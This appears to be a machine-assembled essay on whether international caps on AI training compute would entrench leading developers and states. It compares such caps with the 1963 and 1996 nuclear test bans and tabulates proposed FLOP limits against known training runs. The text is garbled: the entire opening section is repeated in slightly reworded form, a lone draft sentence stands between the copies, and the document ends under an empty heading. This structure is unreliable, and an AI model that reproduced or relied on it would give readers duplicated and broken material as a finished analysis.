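# Whether Caps on Frontier AI Training Runs Would Entrench Leading Developers and States

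## What would a cap on AI training runs limit, and who leads now?

A cap on AI training runs would forbid anyone to train an AI model using more than a set amount of computation. Researchers and campaign groups have proposed such caps since 2023, usually as part of an international treaty, because they fear that ever larger runs will produce systems that people cannot control. Critics reply that a cap would preserve the lead of the companies and states with the strongest models, because everyone behind them would lose the means of catching up. Critics of the nuclear test bans made much the same complaint. The strength of this objection depends on what a cap would forbid and how far the followers are behind the leaders today.

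### Training runs and how to count them

A current AI model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. During a training run, computers process a very large body of text, images or other data and repeatedly adjust the weights to reduce the model's errors. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, so a run of 10^25 FLOP takes ten trillion trillion operations. The law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares FLOP to the distance a car travels and FLOP per second, which describes the hardware, to the car's speed.

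Most of this computation goes into pre-training, which gives the model its general knowledge. Developers then do post-training, for example on specialised tasks or human ratings of the model's answers, which can add much capability for far less computation. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI, concluded that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor GPT-4.5 because post-training had become so productive. Running the finished model is called inference and is separate from training. A single answer takes little computation, but answering hundreds of millions of users can take more than the training did. Some developers publish the weights of their models, known as open-weight models, so that anyone with enough hardware can run or modify them. Others keep the weights and sell access.

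There is no agreed standard for counting training compute. Most estimates cover the final pre-training run and leave out earlier experiments and later post-training, whereas the European Union's AI Act counts all the compute a developer uses to improve the model before release. If a cap ignored post-training, a company with a large finished model could keep improving it, while a company without one would have nothing of that size to improve.

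### Caps and thresholds

Some laws already set compute thresholds, which people often confuse with caps. A developer that crosses a threshold takes on duties but can continue training. The AI Act treats a general-purpose model as a "systemic risk" once its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and the developer then has to evaluate the model and report serious incidents (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety*). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, uses a 10^26 FLOP threshold in a similar way. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports to the government above 10^26 FLOP until President Trump revoked it.

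A cap prohibits training runs above a set amount of compute. Miotti (2023) drafted one of the first in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Under his draft, states would regulate developers above 10^21 FLOP and prohibit systems above 10^24 FLOP, for both civilian and military purposes. The prohibition extends to possessing and using such systems, so it would be much harsher for the leaders than a ban on new training alone, which would let them keep the systems they already have.

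The most detailed proposal takes the milder course on existing models and would let people go on using them. It is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. The agreement would prohibit new training above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs alone. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft lists a second prohibition, on post-training above 10^23 FLOP, which closes the gap described above. The draft would also put every cluster of more than 16 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip), or the equivalent, into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s, roughly what a well-funded university laboratory owns, cost about $500,000 in 2025.

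Other proposals set the cap much higher. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, suggests a hard limit of 10^27 FLOP in *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), along with a limit of 10^20 FLOP per second on how fast a model may run. In his worked example on the *Keep the Future Human* website, the United States first asks its companies to stop larger runs, and may lift the pause if other countries refuse to follow. Miotti has also moved to 10^27 in *A Narrow Path*, a later plan he wrote with others, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). That is a thousand times his 2023 figure, although he anticipated in his draft treaty that states would have to lower the limit as training methods improved.

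Koopmanschap and Barten also record a strict limit of 10^25 FLOP for *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). But Al Ramiah and colleagues introduce the number as an example, from other regulatory proposals, of a ceiling that triggers "higher scrutiny" for anyone who crosses it. Koopmanschap worked on both papers, so his reading carries some weight, but Al Ramiah and colleagues contribute more on how to enforce a limit. They want chips that count their own operations and shut down at the limit, though they concede that this hardware is still years away.

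The table compares these limits with the estimated size of known training runs. The figures for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B come from Scher and colleagues, the figure for Grok 4 comes from Epoch AI's summary of its findings, and the rest come from Epoch AI's list of 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Proposed strict limit | Known model of about this size |
|---|---|---|
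| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues; Miotti | |
| 4 × 10^24 | | DeepSeek-R1 |
| 5 × 10^24 | | gpt-oss-120B |
| 10^25 | Al Ramiah and colleagues, on Koopmanschap and Barten's reading | |
| 2.1 × 10^25 | | GPT-4 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | | Llama 3.1-405B |
| 6.4 × 10^25 | | GPT-4.5 |
| 1.5 × 10^26 | | Claude Opus 4 (speculative) |
| 4.6 × 10^26 | | Grok-3 |
| 5 × 10^26 | | Grok 4 |
| 10^27 | Aguirre; *A Narrow Path* | |
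| No public estimate | | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 |

A limit of 10^24 would forbid a repeat of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Grok 4 used about 500 times that limit. A limit of 10^27 would have allowed every model with a figure in the table. Depending on where it is set, a cap could therefore push new training back by several years or leave room for runs larger than any with a public estimate.

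These figures are less certain than they look. Epoch AI estimates the compute for some models from the hardware and the length of the run. For others it infers the compute from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. There is no figure for the strongest models of 2026. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known run, and the reports from November and early December in its *Our latest work* include no estimate for the newer closed models. Epoch AI does estimate that frontier training compute has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. If that rate held after Grok 4, the largest runs passed 10^27 around the end of 2025, and even the most permissive cap would now limit them. The case of GPT-5 is a reason not to rely on this extrapolation.

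A fixed cap also permits more capable models over time because of algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that yield the same capability from less computation. The law-journal article cites an estimate that these improvements are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a model as good as GPT-4 would need about 7 × 10^23 FLOP by December 2026, which is below the strictest cap in the table.

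### The frontier in late 2026

The frontier means the most capable models at a given time and the developers that train them. Which developer led in November 2026 depended on the test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), a ranking that combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. It scored 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed at about 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60.

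Google held the first three places that month on Arena, a site where users compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from a Chinese technology news outlet. Meta's Muse Wonder was fourth and Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compared models on 206 professional tasks, from chip design to quantitative trading, and GPT-6.2 Astra did best. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google therefore lead, with Meta close behind on some tests.

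Epoch AI counts these four and xAI, the developer of Grok, as the best-resourced frontier developers. It estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five together probably used less than half. But their spending is rising steeply. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

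Open-weight developers trail closed ones, and the gap has probably grown during the year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that open models had trailed the closed frontier by about four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch's capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In late October, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the gap on its own index had widened from 3 points to 12. The best closed model scored 58 and the best open one, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 46, though Moonshot had not yet released its weights. Two weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, 19 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro.

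I would not read the whole jump from 3 to 12 as a change in the models.

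## What would a cap on AI training runs limit, and who leads now?

A cap on AI training runs forbids anyone to train an AI model with more than a stated amount of computation. Researchers and campaign groups have proposed such caps since 2023, usually as part of an international treaty, because they fear that ever larger runs will produce systems that people cannot control. Critics reply that a cap would let the companies and states with the strongest models keep their lead and leave everyone else without the means to catch up. Critics of the nuclear test bans made much the same complaint. How serious the objection to a training cap is depends on what the cap would forbid and how far the followers are behind the leaders today.

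### Training runs and how to count them

A current AI model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. A training run is the computation that sets them. Computers process a very large body of text, images or other data and repeatedly adjust the weights to reduce the model's errors. Engineers measure a run's size in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and write the totals as powers of ten, so 10^25 FLOP is ten trillion trillion operations. The law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares FLOP to the distance a car travels and FLOP per second, which describes the hardware, to the car's speed.

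Most of this computation has traditionally gone into pre-training, which gives the model its general knowledge. Developers then do post-training, for example on specialised tasks or human ratings of the model's answers, which can add much capability for far less computation. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI, concluded that gains from post-training let OpenAI use less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Running the finished model, called inference, takes little computation per answer, but answering hundreds of millions of users can take more computation in total than training did. Some developers release open-weight models, whose published weights let anyone with enough hardware run or modify them. Others keep the weights private and sell access.

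There is no agreed standard for counting training compute. Most estimates cover the final pre-training run and leave out earlier experiments and later post-training, whereas the European Union's AI Act counts everything a developer does to improve the model before release. If a cap ignored post-training, a company that already had a large model could keep improving it, while a company without one would have nothing of that size to improve.

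### Caps and thresholds

Compute thresholds are already law, but unlike caps, they let developers who cross them keep training, subject to extra duties. The EU's AI Act places a general-purpose model in the class of "systemic risk" once its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025). The developer then has to evaluate the model and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, uses 10^26 in a similar way. President Biden's 2023 executive order also used 10^26, as a trigger for reports to the government, until President Trump revoked it.

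A cap prohibits training runs above a set amount of compute. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an early proposal, would have states regulate developers above 10^21 FLOP and prohibit systems above 10^24 FLOP, for both civilian and military purposes. The prohibition also covers possessing and using such systems. This would be much harsher on the leaders than a ban on new training alone, which would let them keep the systems they have.

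The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. It would let people keep using today's models. It would prohibit new training above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs alone. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft also lists a ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP, so that developers could not get around the training limit by reworking old models. Every cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s, an Nvidia AI chip, would have to move into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory has about that many.

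Other proposals set a much higher limit. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, suggests a hard limit of 10^27 FLOP on training runs and a limit of 10^20 FLOP per second on how fast a model may run. His worked example, on the *Keep the Future Human* website, begins with the United States asking companies to stop larger runs, on the understanding that it may lift the pause if other countries refuse to follow. Miotti has also moved to 10^27 FLOP in *A Narrow Path*, a later plan he co-wrote, according to the comparison in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). That is a thousand times his 2023 figure, although he expected in his draft treaty that states would have to lower the limit as training methods improved.

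Koopmanschap and Barten also list *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) as proposing a strict limit of 10^25 FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues, however, introduce the number as an example, from other regulatory proposals, of a ceiling that triggers "higher scrutiny" for anyone who crosses it. Koopmanschap worked on both papers, so his reading carries some weight, but the 2025 paper is mostly about enforcement. Al Ramiah and colleagues want chips that count their own operations and shut down at the limit, hardware that they concede is not yet available.

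The table compares these limits with the estimated size of known training runs. The figures for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B come from Scher and colleagues, the Grok 4 figure comes from Epoch AI's summary of its findings, and the rest come from Epoch AI's list of 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Proposed strict limit | Known model of about this size |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues; Miotti | |
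| 4 × 10^24 | | DeepSeek-R1 |
| 5 × 10^24 | | gpt-oss-120B |
| 10^25 | Al Ramiah and colleagues, on Koopmanschap and Barten's reading | |
| 2.1 × 10^25 | | GPT-4 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | | Llama 3.1-405B |
| 6.4 × 10^25 | | GPT-4.5 |
| 1.5 × 10^26 | | Claude Opus 4 (speculative) |
| 4.6 × 10^26 | | Grok-3 |
| 5 × 10^26 | | Grok 4 |
| 10^27 | Aguirre; *A Narrow Path* | |
| No estimate from Epoch AI | | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 |

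A limit of 10^24 would forbid a repeat of the training run for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Grok 4's run was about 500 times that limit. A limit of 10^27 would have stopped none of the models with a figure in the table. A cap could therefore set the size of new runs back by several years or leave room for runs twice as large as Grok 4's.

These compute figures are uncertain. Epoch AI calculates some from the hardware and the length of the run, and infers others from test scores, a method that misses the true value by a factor of 2.2 on average. There are no figures for the strongest models of 2026. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known run, and the reports from November and early December in its *Our latest work* include no estimate for the newer closed models. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown roughly fivefold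 a year since 2020. If that rate held after Grok 4, the largest runs passed 10^27 around the end of 2025, and even the most permissive cap would now limit them. But OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which is a reason to doubt the extrapolation.

A fixed cap also allows more capable models over time, because algorithmic progress (better methods) yields the same capability from less computation. The law-journal article cites an estimate that this progress is equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a model as good as GPT-4 would need about 7 × 10^23 FLOP by December 2026, which is below the strictest cap in the table.

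### The frontier in late 2026

The frontier means the most capable models at a given time and the developers that train them. Who led in November 2026 depended on the test. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on a combination of tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported its score as 65. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed at about 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60.

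Google held the first three places that month on Arena, a site where users compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from the Chinese technology news outlet IT之家. Meta's Muse Wonder was fourth and Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compared models on 206 professional tasks, from chip design to quantitative trading, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google therefore lead, with Meta close behind on some tests.

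Epoch AI names these four and xAI, the developer of Grok, as the best-resourced frontier developers. It estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five together probably used less than half. But their spending is rising steeply. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

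Open-weight developers trail the closed frontier, and the gap has probably grown during the year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that open models had been about four months behind since January. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch's capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In late October Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the gap on its index had widened from 3 points to 12. The best closed model scored 58, and the best open one, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 46, though Moonshot had not yet released its weights. In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, 19 points above Kimi's October score.

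Some of the jump from 3 to 12 may come from a change in the index. Artificial Analysis announced the new figure together with a new version, in which tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the score. Developers cannot tune their models to questions they have never seen, so the new figure may be more accurate, but it does not prove that open developers fell nine points further behind in a few weeks.

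The strongest open-weight models (Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM) all come from Chinese companies, so measuring how far open-weight models lag is largely the same as measuring how far Chinese models lag. Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company was about six months behind the United States in 2025. In late November 2026, the best Chinese model in Arena's overall ranking was Kimi K3, which was 22nd with 1488 points against the leader's 1527. On the usual reading of such scores, voters would prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. Alibaba's closed model, Qwen4-Max, ranked ninth in web development. The gap in hardware is far larger. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

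### What entrenchment means

Entrenchment is a lasting lead that followers cannot close, unlike the lead of some months that is ordinary in a fast-moving industry. It shows in the capability gap, in power, and in the chance of being overtaken. The capability gap is the distance, in months or test points, between a leader's best model and a latecomer's. A latecomer is a company or state that is behind the frontier and might want to reach it.

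Power covers market share, revenue, computing capacity and a say in the rules. Under MIRI's draft treaty, for instance, any amendment would need the agreement of an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China. Test scores would not reflect that advantage. The charge of regulatory capture, that leading firms would shape a cap for their own benefit, is also about power.

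The chance of being overtaken is the probability that a current follower takes the lead within a given period. It is currently high among the top developers. Anthropic led Artificial Analysis' index in late October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon then moved ahead, and Anthropic was back in front by mid-November, but no latecomer took the lead in that time. The chance of being overtaken can fall even as the capability gap shrinks. If a cap stopped the leaders and let others reach the same limit, the gap would narrow, but nobody could lawfully pass the leaders by training a larger model.

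### Caps in the politics of 2026

The idea of a prohibition reached a wide public late in 2025, when tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement against developing superintelligence (AI far better than humans at every mental task) unless there is scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. MIRI published its draft treaty that November. In 2026 the debate turned to how to achieve a prohibition. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a global prohibition, opposes a ban on new data centers in the United States alone. The group regards such a ban as unilateral disarmament and wants agreements that would bind each country only as others join.

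In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for "pacing", which means slowing the improvement of the most capable models without stopping it, and raised the question of whether to limit compute or capabilities. Companies have restricted who may use some of their models. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) notes that Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2, a version of Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, mainly to organisations that pass its verification. OpenAI confines its GPT-6 Cyber model to approved security customers. Neither restriction limits the size of a training run. No cap is in force anywhere, and Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that the political will for the cap they proposed did not yet exist.

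## Does the argument that test bans froze the nuclear ranking carry over to AI?

Nobody has enforced a cap on training runs, so people debating caps often look to nuclear testing, which governments have twice agreed to restrict after some of them had already conducted hundreds of tests. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated in Moscow, bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allows them underground. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans them everywhere. India rejected the text in the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that drafted it, which could act only by consensus. So Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, where 158 states voted for it and India, Bhutan and Libya voted against. The 1996 treaty has still not entered into force because 44 named states must ratify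 it first. AP reported at the end of August 2026 that nine had not, including the United States, China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Even so, no state has announced a nuclear explosion since North Korea's in 2017.

### The charge against the test bans

China made the charge on the day it first tested a bomb, 16 October 1964. In the Chinese government's *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), Beijing called the Partial Test Ban Treaty a fraud that tried to "consolidate the nuclear monopoly" of the three powers that signed it in Moscow. It complained that the United States had since gone on making weapons from the results of earlier tests and had set off several dozen more explosions underground. India brought a similar complaint against the second treaty three decades later. The argument needs five premises:

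1. States learn how to build advanced nuclear weapons by testing them.
2. The leading states have already tested, and they keep the data and the weapons.
3. A ban denies latecomers the tests they would need.
4. The leaders can go on improving their weapons by other means.
5. Nothing in the ban obliges the leaders to disarm.

If all five hold, each state stays roughly where it stood when the ban began. The table adds up the yearly counts in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* to show how far apart the states were at the two dates. The association, an American group that supports the test bans, counts simultaneous explosions as one test, so the five devices India set off in May 1998 appear as two tests.

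| State | Tests to the end of 1963 | 1964 to 1996 | After 1996 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 347 | 683 | 0 | 1,030 |
| Soviet Union/Russia | 221 | 494 | 0 | 715 |
| France | 9 | 201 | 0 | 210 |
| Britain | 23 | 22 | 0 | 45 |
| China | 0 | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| India | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| North Korea | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Governments behaved as if knowledge came from tests. During negotiations for the second treaty, France and China announced that they needed a few last explosions to collect enough data to stop, according to *30 years later* (2026), a review by IPPNW, an international federation of physicians who oppose nuclear weapons. The two countries together carried out twelve tests from 1994 to 1996, after Britain, Russia and the United States had stopped.

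The first treaty hardly restrained the states that wrote it. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 591 tests by the end of 1963 and another 1,199 afterwards, so about two thirds of their testing came after they had signed it. Underground testing could fully replace the banned tests for most purposes. The second treaty left open substitutes that were less powerful but much harder for a newcomer to use, including computer simulation and sub-critical tests, in which scientists compress nuclear material with ordinary explosives without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction.

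On 20 June 1996, India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, told a session in Geneva that the emerging treaty was shaped more by the "technological preferences of the nuclear-weapon States" than by the needs of disarmament, according to the United Nations' *Disagreement Remains on Key Issues in Nuclear Test-Ban Talks* (1996). She said that other delegations had blocked India's attempts to write disarmament into the treaty, and that India would not accept some countries relying on nuclear weapons for their security while denying that right to others. Iran's representative objected more directly to substitutes for testing, saying that a treaty was not comprehensive if it let the nuclear powers go on improving their weapons through simulation and sub-critical tests.

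According to Outlook India's *The scope of CTBT*, India wanted negotiators to delete the word "explosion" from the main prohibition so that the ban would also cover laboratory tests and simulation, but they kept it. India withdrew its stations from the treaty's monitoring network on 26 June. Two days later, a new clause appeared that made entry into force depend on India's ratification, a condition India had said it would not tolerate. In his *Statement re* the treaty, foreign minister Gujral (1996) told parliament that the talks had failed because the nuclear states wanted to "retain their nuclear hegemony".

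### What latecomers did anyway

The ranking did not freeze after 1963. China exploded its first bomb a year after the Partial Test Ban Treaty took effect and its first hydrogen bomb in June 1967, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*. France had begun testing four years before China but did not explode a hydrogen bomb until August 1968. China therefore overtook France while the ban was in force, and both countries entered the small group with thermonuclear weapons. Neither had joined the treaty. India tested underground in 1974, which the treaty allowed.

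The 1996 treaty also did not keep newcomers out. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998 and North Korea tested from 2006 to 2017, and none of the three had signed. In *Indian and Pakistani Nuclear Tests?*, a briefing for the US Congress, Medalia (1996) looked at what India and Pakistan could each learn from testing and concluded that India might feel the stronger compulsion to test. India did test first.

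These cases refute the claim that a ban keeps newcomers out, but they weaken the argument's premises less than they seem to, because every newcomer was outside the ban it supposedly defeated. India's statements after its tests support the critics. In *Evolution of India's Nuclear Policy*, a paper laid before parliament that month, the Indian government said that joining the ban in 1996 would have held India's nuclear potential at an "unacceptably low level". It also said that the five explosions had greatly improved Indian scientists' ability to simulate new designs and had made sub-critical experiments possible. India had needed real tests to gain the leaders' substitutes for testing, and it announced its own moratorium once it had them.

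The record since 1996 is therefore consistent with a narrower version of the charge. Latecomers could still acquire nuclear weapons, but none has come close to the American or Russian stock of test data. It is less clear that the treaty is the reason. India described its short series as the minimum it needed for a credible deterrent, and a state that wants only to deter attack has little use for a thousand tests. The American and Russian testing programmes had also stopped before the treaty, with Moscow announcing a moratorium in 1991 and the United States following in 1992.

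The date of the ban mattered too. Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, proposed a standstill on testing in April 1954, when by the Indian government's count there had been fewer than 65 tests worldwide. By the time the 1996 treaty opened for signature, the five recognised nuclear powers had carried out 2,045. India, which had asked for a ban early, was objecting to one that came after the leaders had learned most of what they wanted to know.

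### Where the comparison holds

A training cap is closer to a third, less famous agreement than to either of these treaties. In the mid-1970s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, around ten times the size of the Hiroshima explosion, though the limit did not enter into force until 1990. According to the Arms Control Association, the two states went on designing and producing new weapons, and from 1977 onwards the United States conducted 230 tests and the Soviet Union 259. A training cap would likewise set a maximum size and permit a great deal below it. Unlike a total ban, it would leave latecomers some lawful room to improve, but the leaders would have the same room.

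The premise that the leaders already have the results carries over to AI, at least in its simple form. Companies that trained large models before a cap would still have them afterwards, and even the MIRI draft would let people go on using them. A developer that expected a cap in a year would also have a strong reason to finish its largest run first, much as France and China finished their last nuclear tests before signing the test ban. A long notice period would reward that.

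The premise that a ban denies latecomers what they need also carries over, and may be stronger for AI. India and Pakistan could test against the wishes of the leading states because they had their own nuclear material and bomb designs. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given while his group was still drafting its treaty, guessed that about three factories produce all of the main processors in AI chips, and that inspectors could track everything that leaves them.

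Scher and colleagues would enforce a training cap with export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, the destruction of a defiant country's AI infrastructure. The penalties in the 1996 treaty, as IPPNW describes them, are much milder: suspension, loss of members' rights and, at worst, referral to the United Nations. India never joined, so it could not be suspended or lose those rights. The defiance of 1964 and 1998 is the best evidence against the critics of the test bans, but it therefore does little to show that a latecomer could defy a training cap. Whether one could would depend on how completely the leading states enforced the cap. Scher and colleagues expect that an agreement between the United States and China alone, without global enforcement, would hold only until the next closest developer caught up, probably in a couple of years.

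In 1964 China was a latecomer denouncing a nuclear monopoly, but under the MIRI draft it would be one of the two founding members of the council that runs the agreement. In 1996 Iran's delegate objected to giving states that had acquired nuclear weapons any permanent place on the test ban's council. India, or a European government with ambitions in AI, could raise almost the same objection to the MIRI council.

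### Where it breaks down

The argument's weakest premise, when applied to AI, is that the knowledge comes only from the forbidden experiment. A latecomer wants the capability, and the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling. On the estimate cited earlier, a model as good as GPT-4 would now fit under even the strictest proposed limit. Better methods have no comparable effect under a nuclear test ban, which forbids explosions of any size. The premise at first looks stronger for AI than for bombs because a training run produces the model itself, while a nuclear test tells scientists whether a design works. A company that has never done a large run therefore has no large model, but it may not need one to match an earlier model's capability.

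People who favour limits on computation concede that better algorithms could weaken those limits. Scher told his audience that AI progress comes from both chips and algorithms, and that if a treaty banned progress in only one, the other would continue, often in ways that are hard to predict. Belfield says his own proposals would be much less attractive if algorithms improved a great deal, or if developers learned to spread a training run across many sites. Both have a stake in computation being decisive, so their doubts deserve some weight. A latecomer that could never afford the largest training run may still be able to get a better algorithm, but the leaders can use the same algorithm and have more researchers looking for the next one.

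AI leaders also have a weaker hold on what they already have than nuclear states do, because a model is a file that can be copied whole, while its owner keeps the original. Belfield reported in September 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the American research organisation RAND, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs or its own insiders from stealing its models. Companies may well have tightened their security since. Some developers also release their models' weights publicly, whereas no nuclear power has given away warheads. These open-weight models trail the closed ones, but anyone with the hardware can build on them.

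A latecomer that cannot copy a stronger model can also imitate it through distillation, which means collecting the model's answers and training its own model to reproduce them. This takes far less computation than learning the same abilities from raw data, though the result usually falls short of the original. An imitator stays behind leaders who keep improving, but it could narrow the gap if a cap stopped their progress. This has no parallel in the nuclear case, because a state cannot learn to build a warhead by watching another state's warheads work. Leaders can make imitation harder by restricting who uses their best models, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do with some of theirs. A limit on post-training would also hamper it, because distillation is a form of training.

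AI methods spread through published papers and people who change jobs, whereas nuclear weapons knowledge was much more tightly controlled. Scher describes an American doctrine called "born secret", under which an idea about nuclear weapons is classified from the moment somebody has it. He offers it as a precedent for restricting AI research, but acknowledges that it is extreme and may be unconstitutional. If governments applied something like it to AI, the leaders would keep their methods to themselves, and one of the main differences between AI and the nuclear case would disappear.

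### What the wording of a cap would decide

Whether the leaders would have substitutes for the banned training runs depends on how the cap is written. If it covered only the first, general stage of training, developers could still do small experiments and post-training. They could also use more computation at run time, for example by having a model work through a problem at length or make many attempts and choose the best, which often gives better answers from an unchanged model. Scher's talk describes roughly this kind of arrangement, in which monitored chips may be used for running existing models and for small experiments, but not for large training runs. He thinks it would be suitable only while nobody has trained a dangerous model.

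These substitutes differ in how much they favour the leaders. Small experiments are the closest to simulation, because researchers use them to predict the results of larger runs, and a university can carry them out. Post-training favours developers that already have a large model to improve. Open-weight models reduce that advantage, but only up to the quality of the best one published. Run-time computation favours whoever owns the most chips, and of the caps described earlier, only Aguirre's limits how fast a model may run. A company with a strong closed model and a very large data center could therefore keep improving its service for years under a loosely written cap, much as the nuclear powers kept improving their weapons through underground tests after 1963.

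The MIRI draft closes most of these routes. It limits post-training, and it restricts research on better algorithms because Scher and colleagues expect models to keep improving without larger runs. India sought a similarly broad ban in 1996 when it asked for the word "explosion" to be removed from the draft test ban treaty. But if the negotiators had accepted the wider ban and nothing else, Indian scientists would have lost simulation as well as explosions, when India had conducted one test and the United States 1,030. A ban on AI research would likewise stop the leaders from pulling further ahead, but it would also take away the latecomers' best lawful means of catching up. It would be hard to verify too, which Scher calls one of the weak points of his plan. He estimates that inspectors might have to interview or watch one or two thousand technical staff at the top companies, and perhaps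 100,000 people if hardware firms and others are included.

India always wanted the wider test ban to commit the nuclear states to disarm by a fixed date, so that they would give up their weapons as well as their experiments. Almost all proposals for a training cap lack an equivalent commitment. The exception is Miotti's 2023 draft, which would ban possession and so make the leaders switch off the models that put them ahead. This answers the critics' last premise in principle, but inspectors would have to confirm that no copy of a model remained anywhere, and a file is far easier to hide than a warhead.

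Without such a rule, the value of the leaders' existing models would depend on how the cap affected research. If methods kept improving, a model trained in 2026 would lose its advantage as others matched it with less computation. If research also stopped, the model could stay ahead for as long as the agreement lasted. A cap that limited large runs, post-training and research but let the leaders keep their models for their own use would therefore come closest to what China and India said the test bans had done.

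## Would a cap widen or close the gap between leaders and followers?

A cap set at or above the size of the leaders' largest training runs would let a follower catch up within about two years, if the follower kept spending. One set far below that size would keep the leaders ahead for several years, if they kept the models they already have. Both results come from simple arithmetic that leaves out several advantages leaders would keep under any cap. Followers struggle to catch up without a cap too, so a cap could leave them behind and still be better for them than no cap.

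### What cheaper training does for each side

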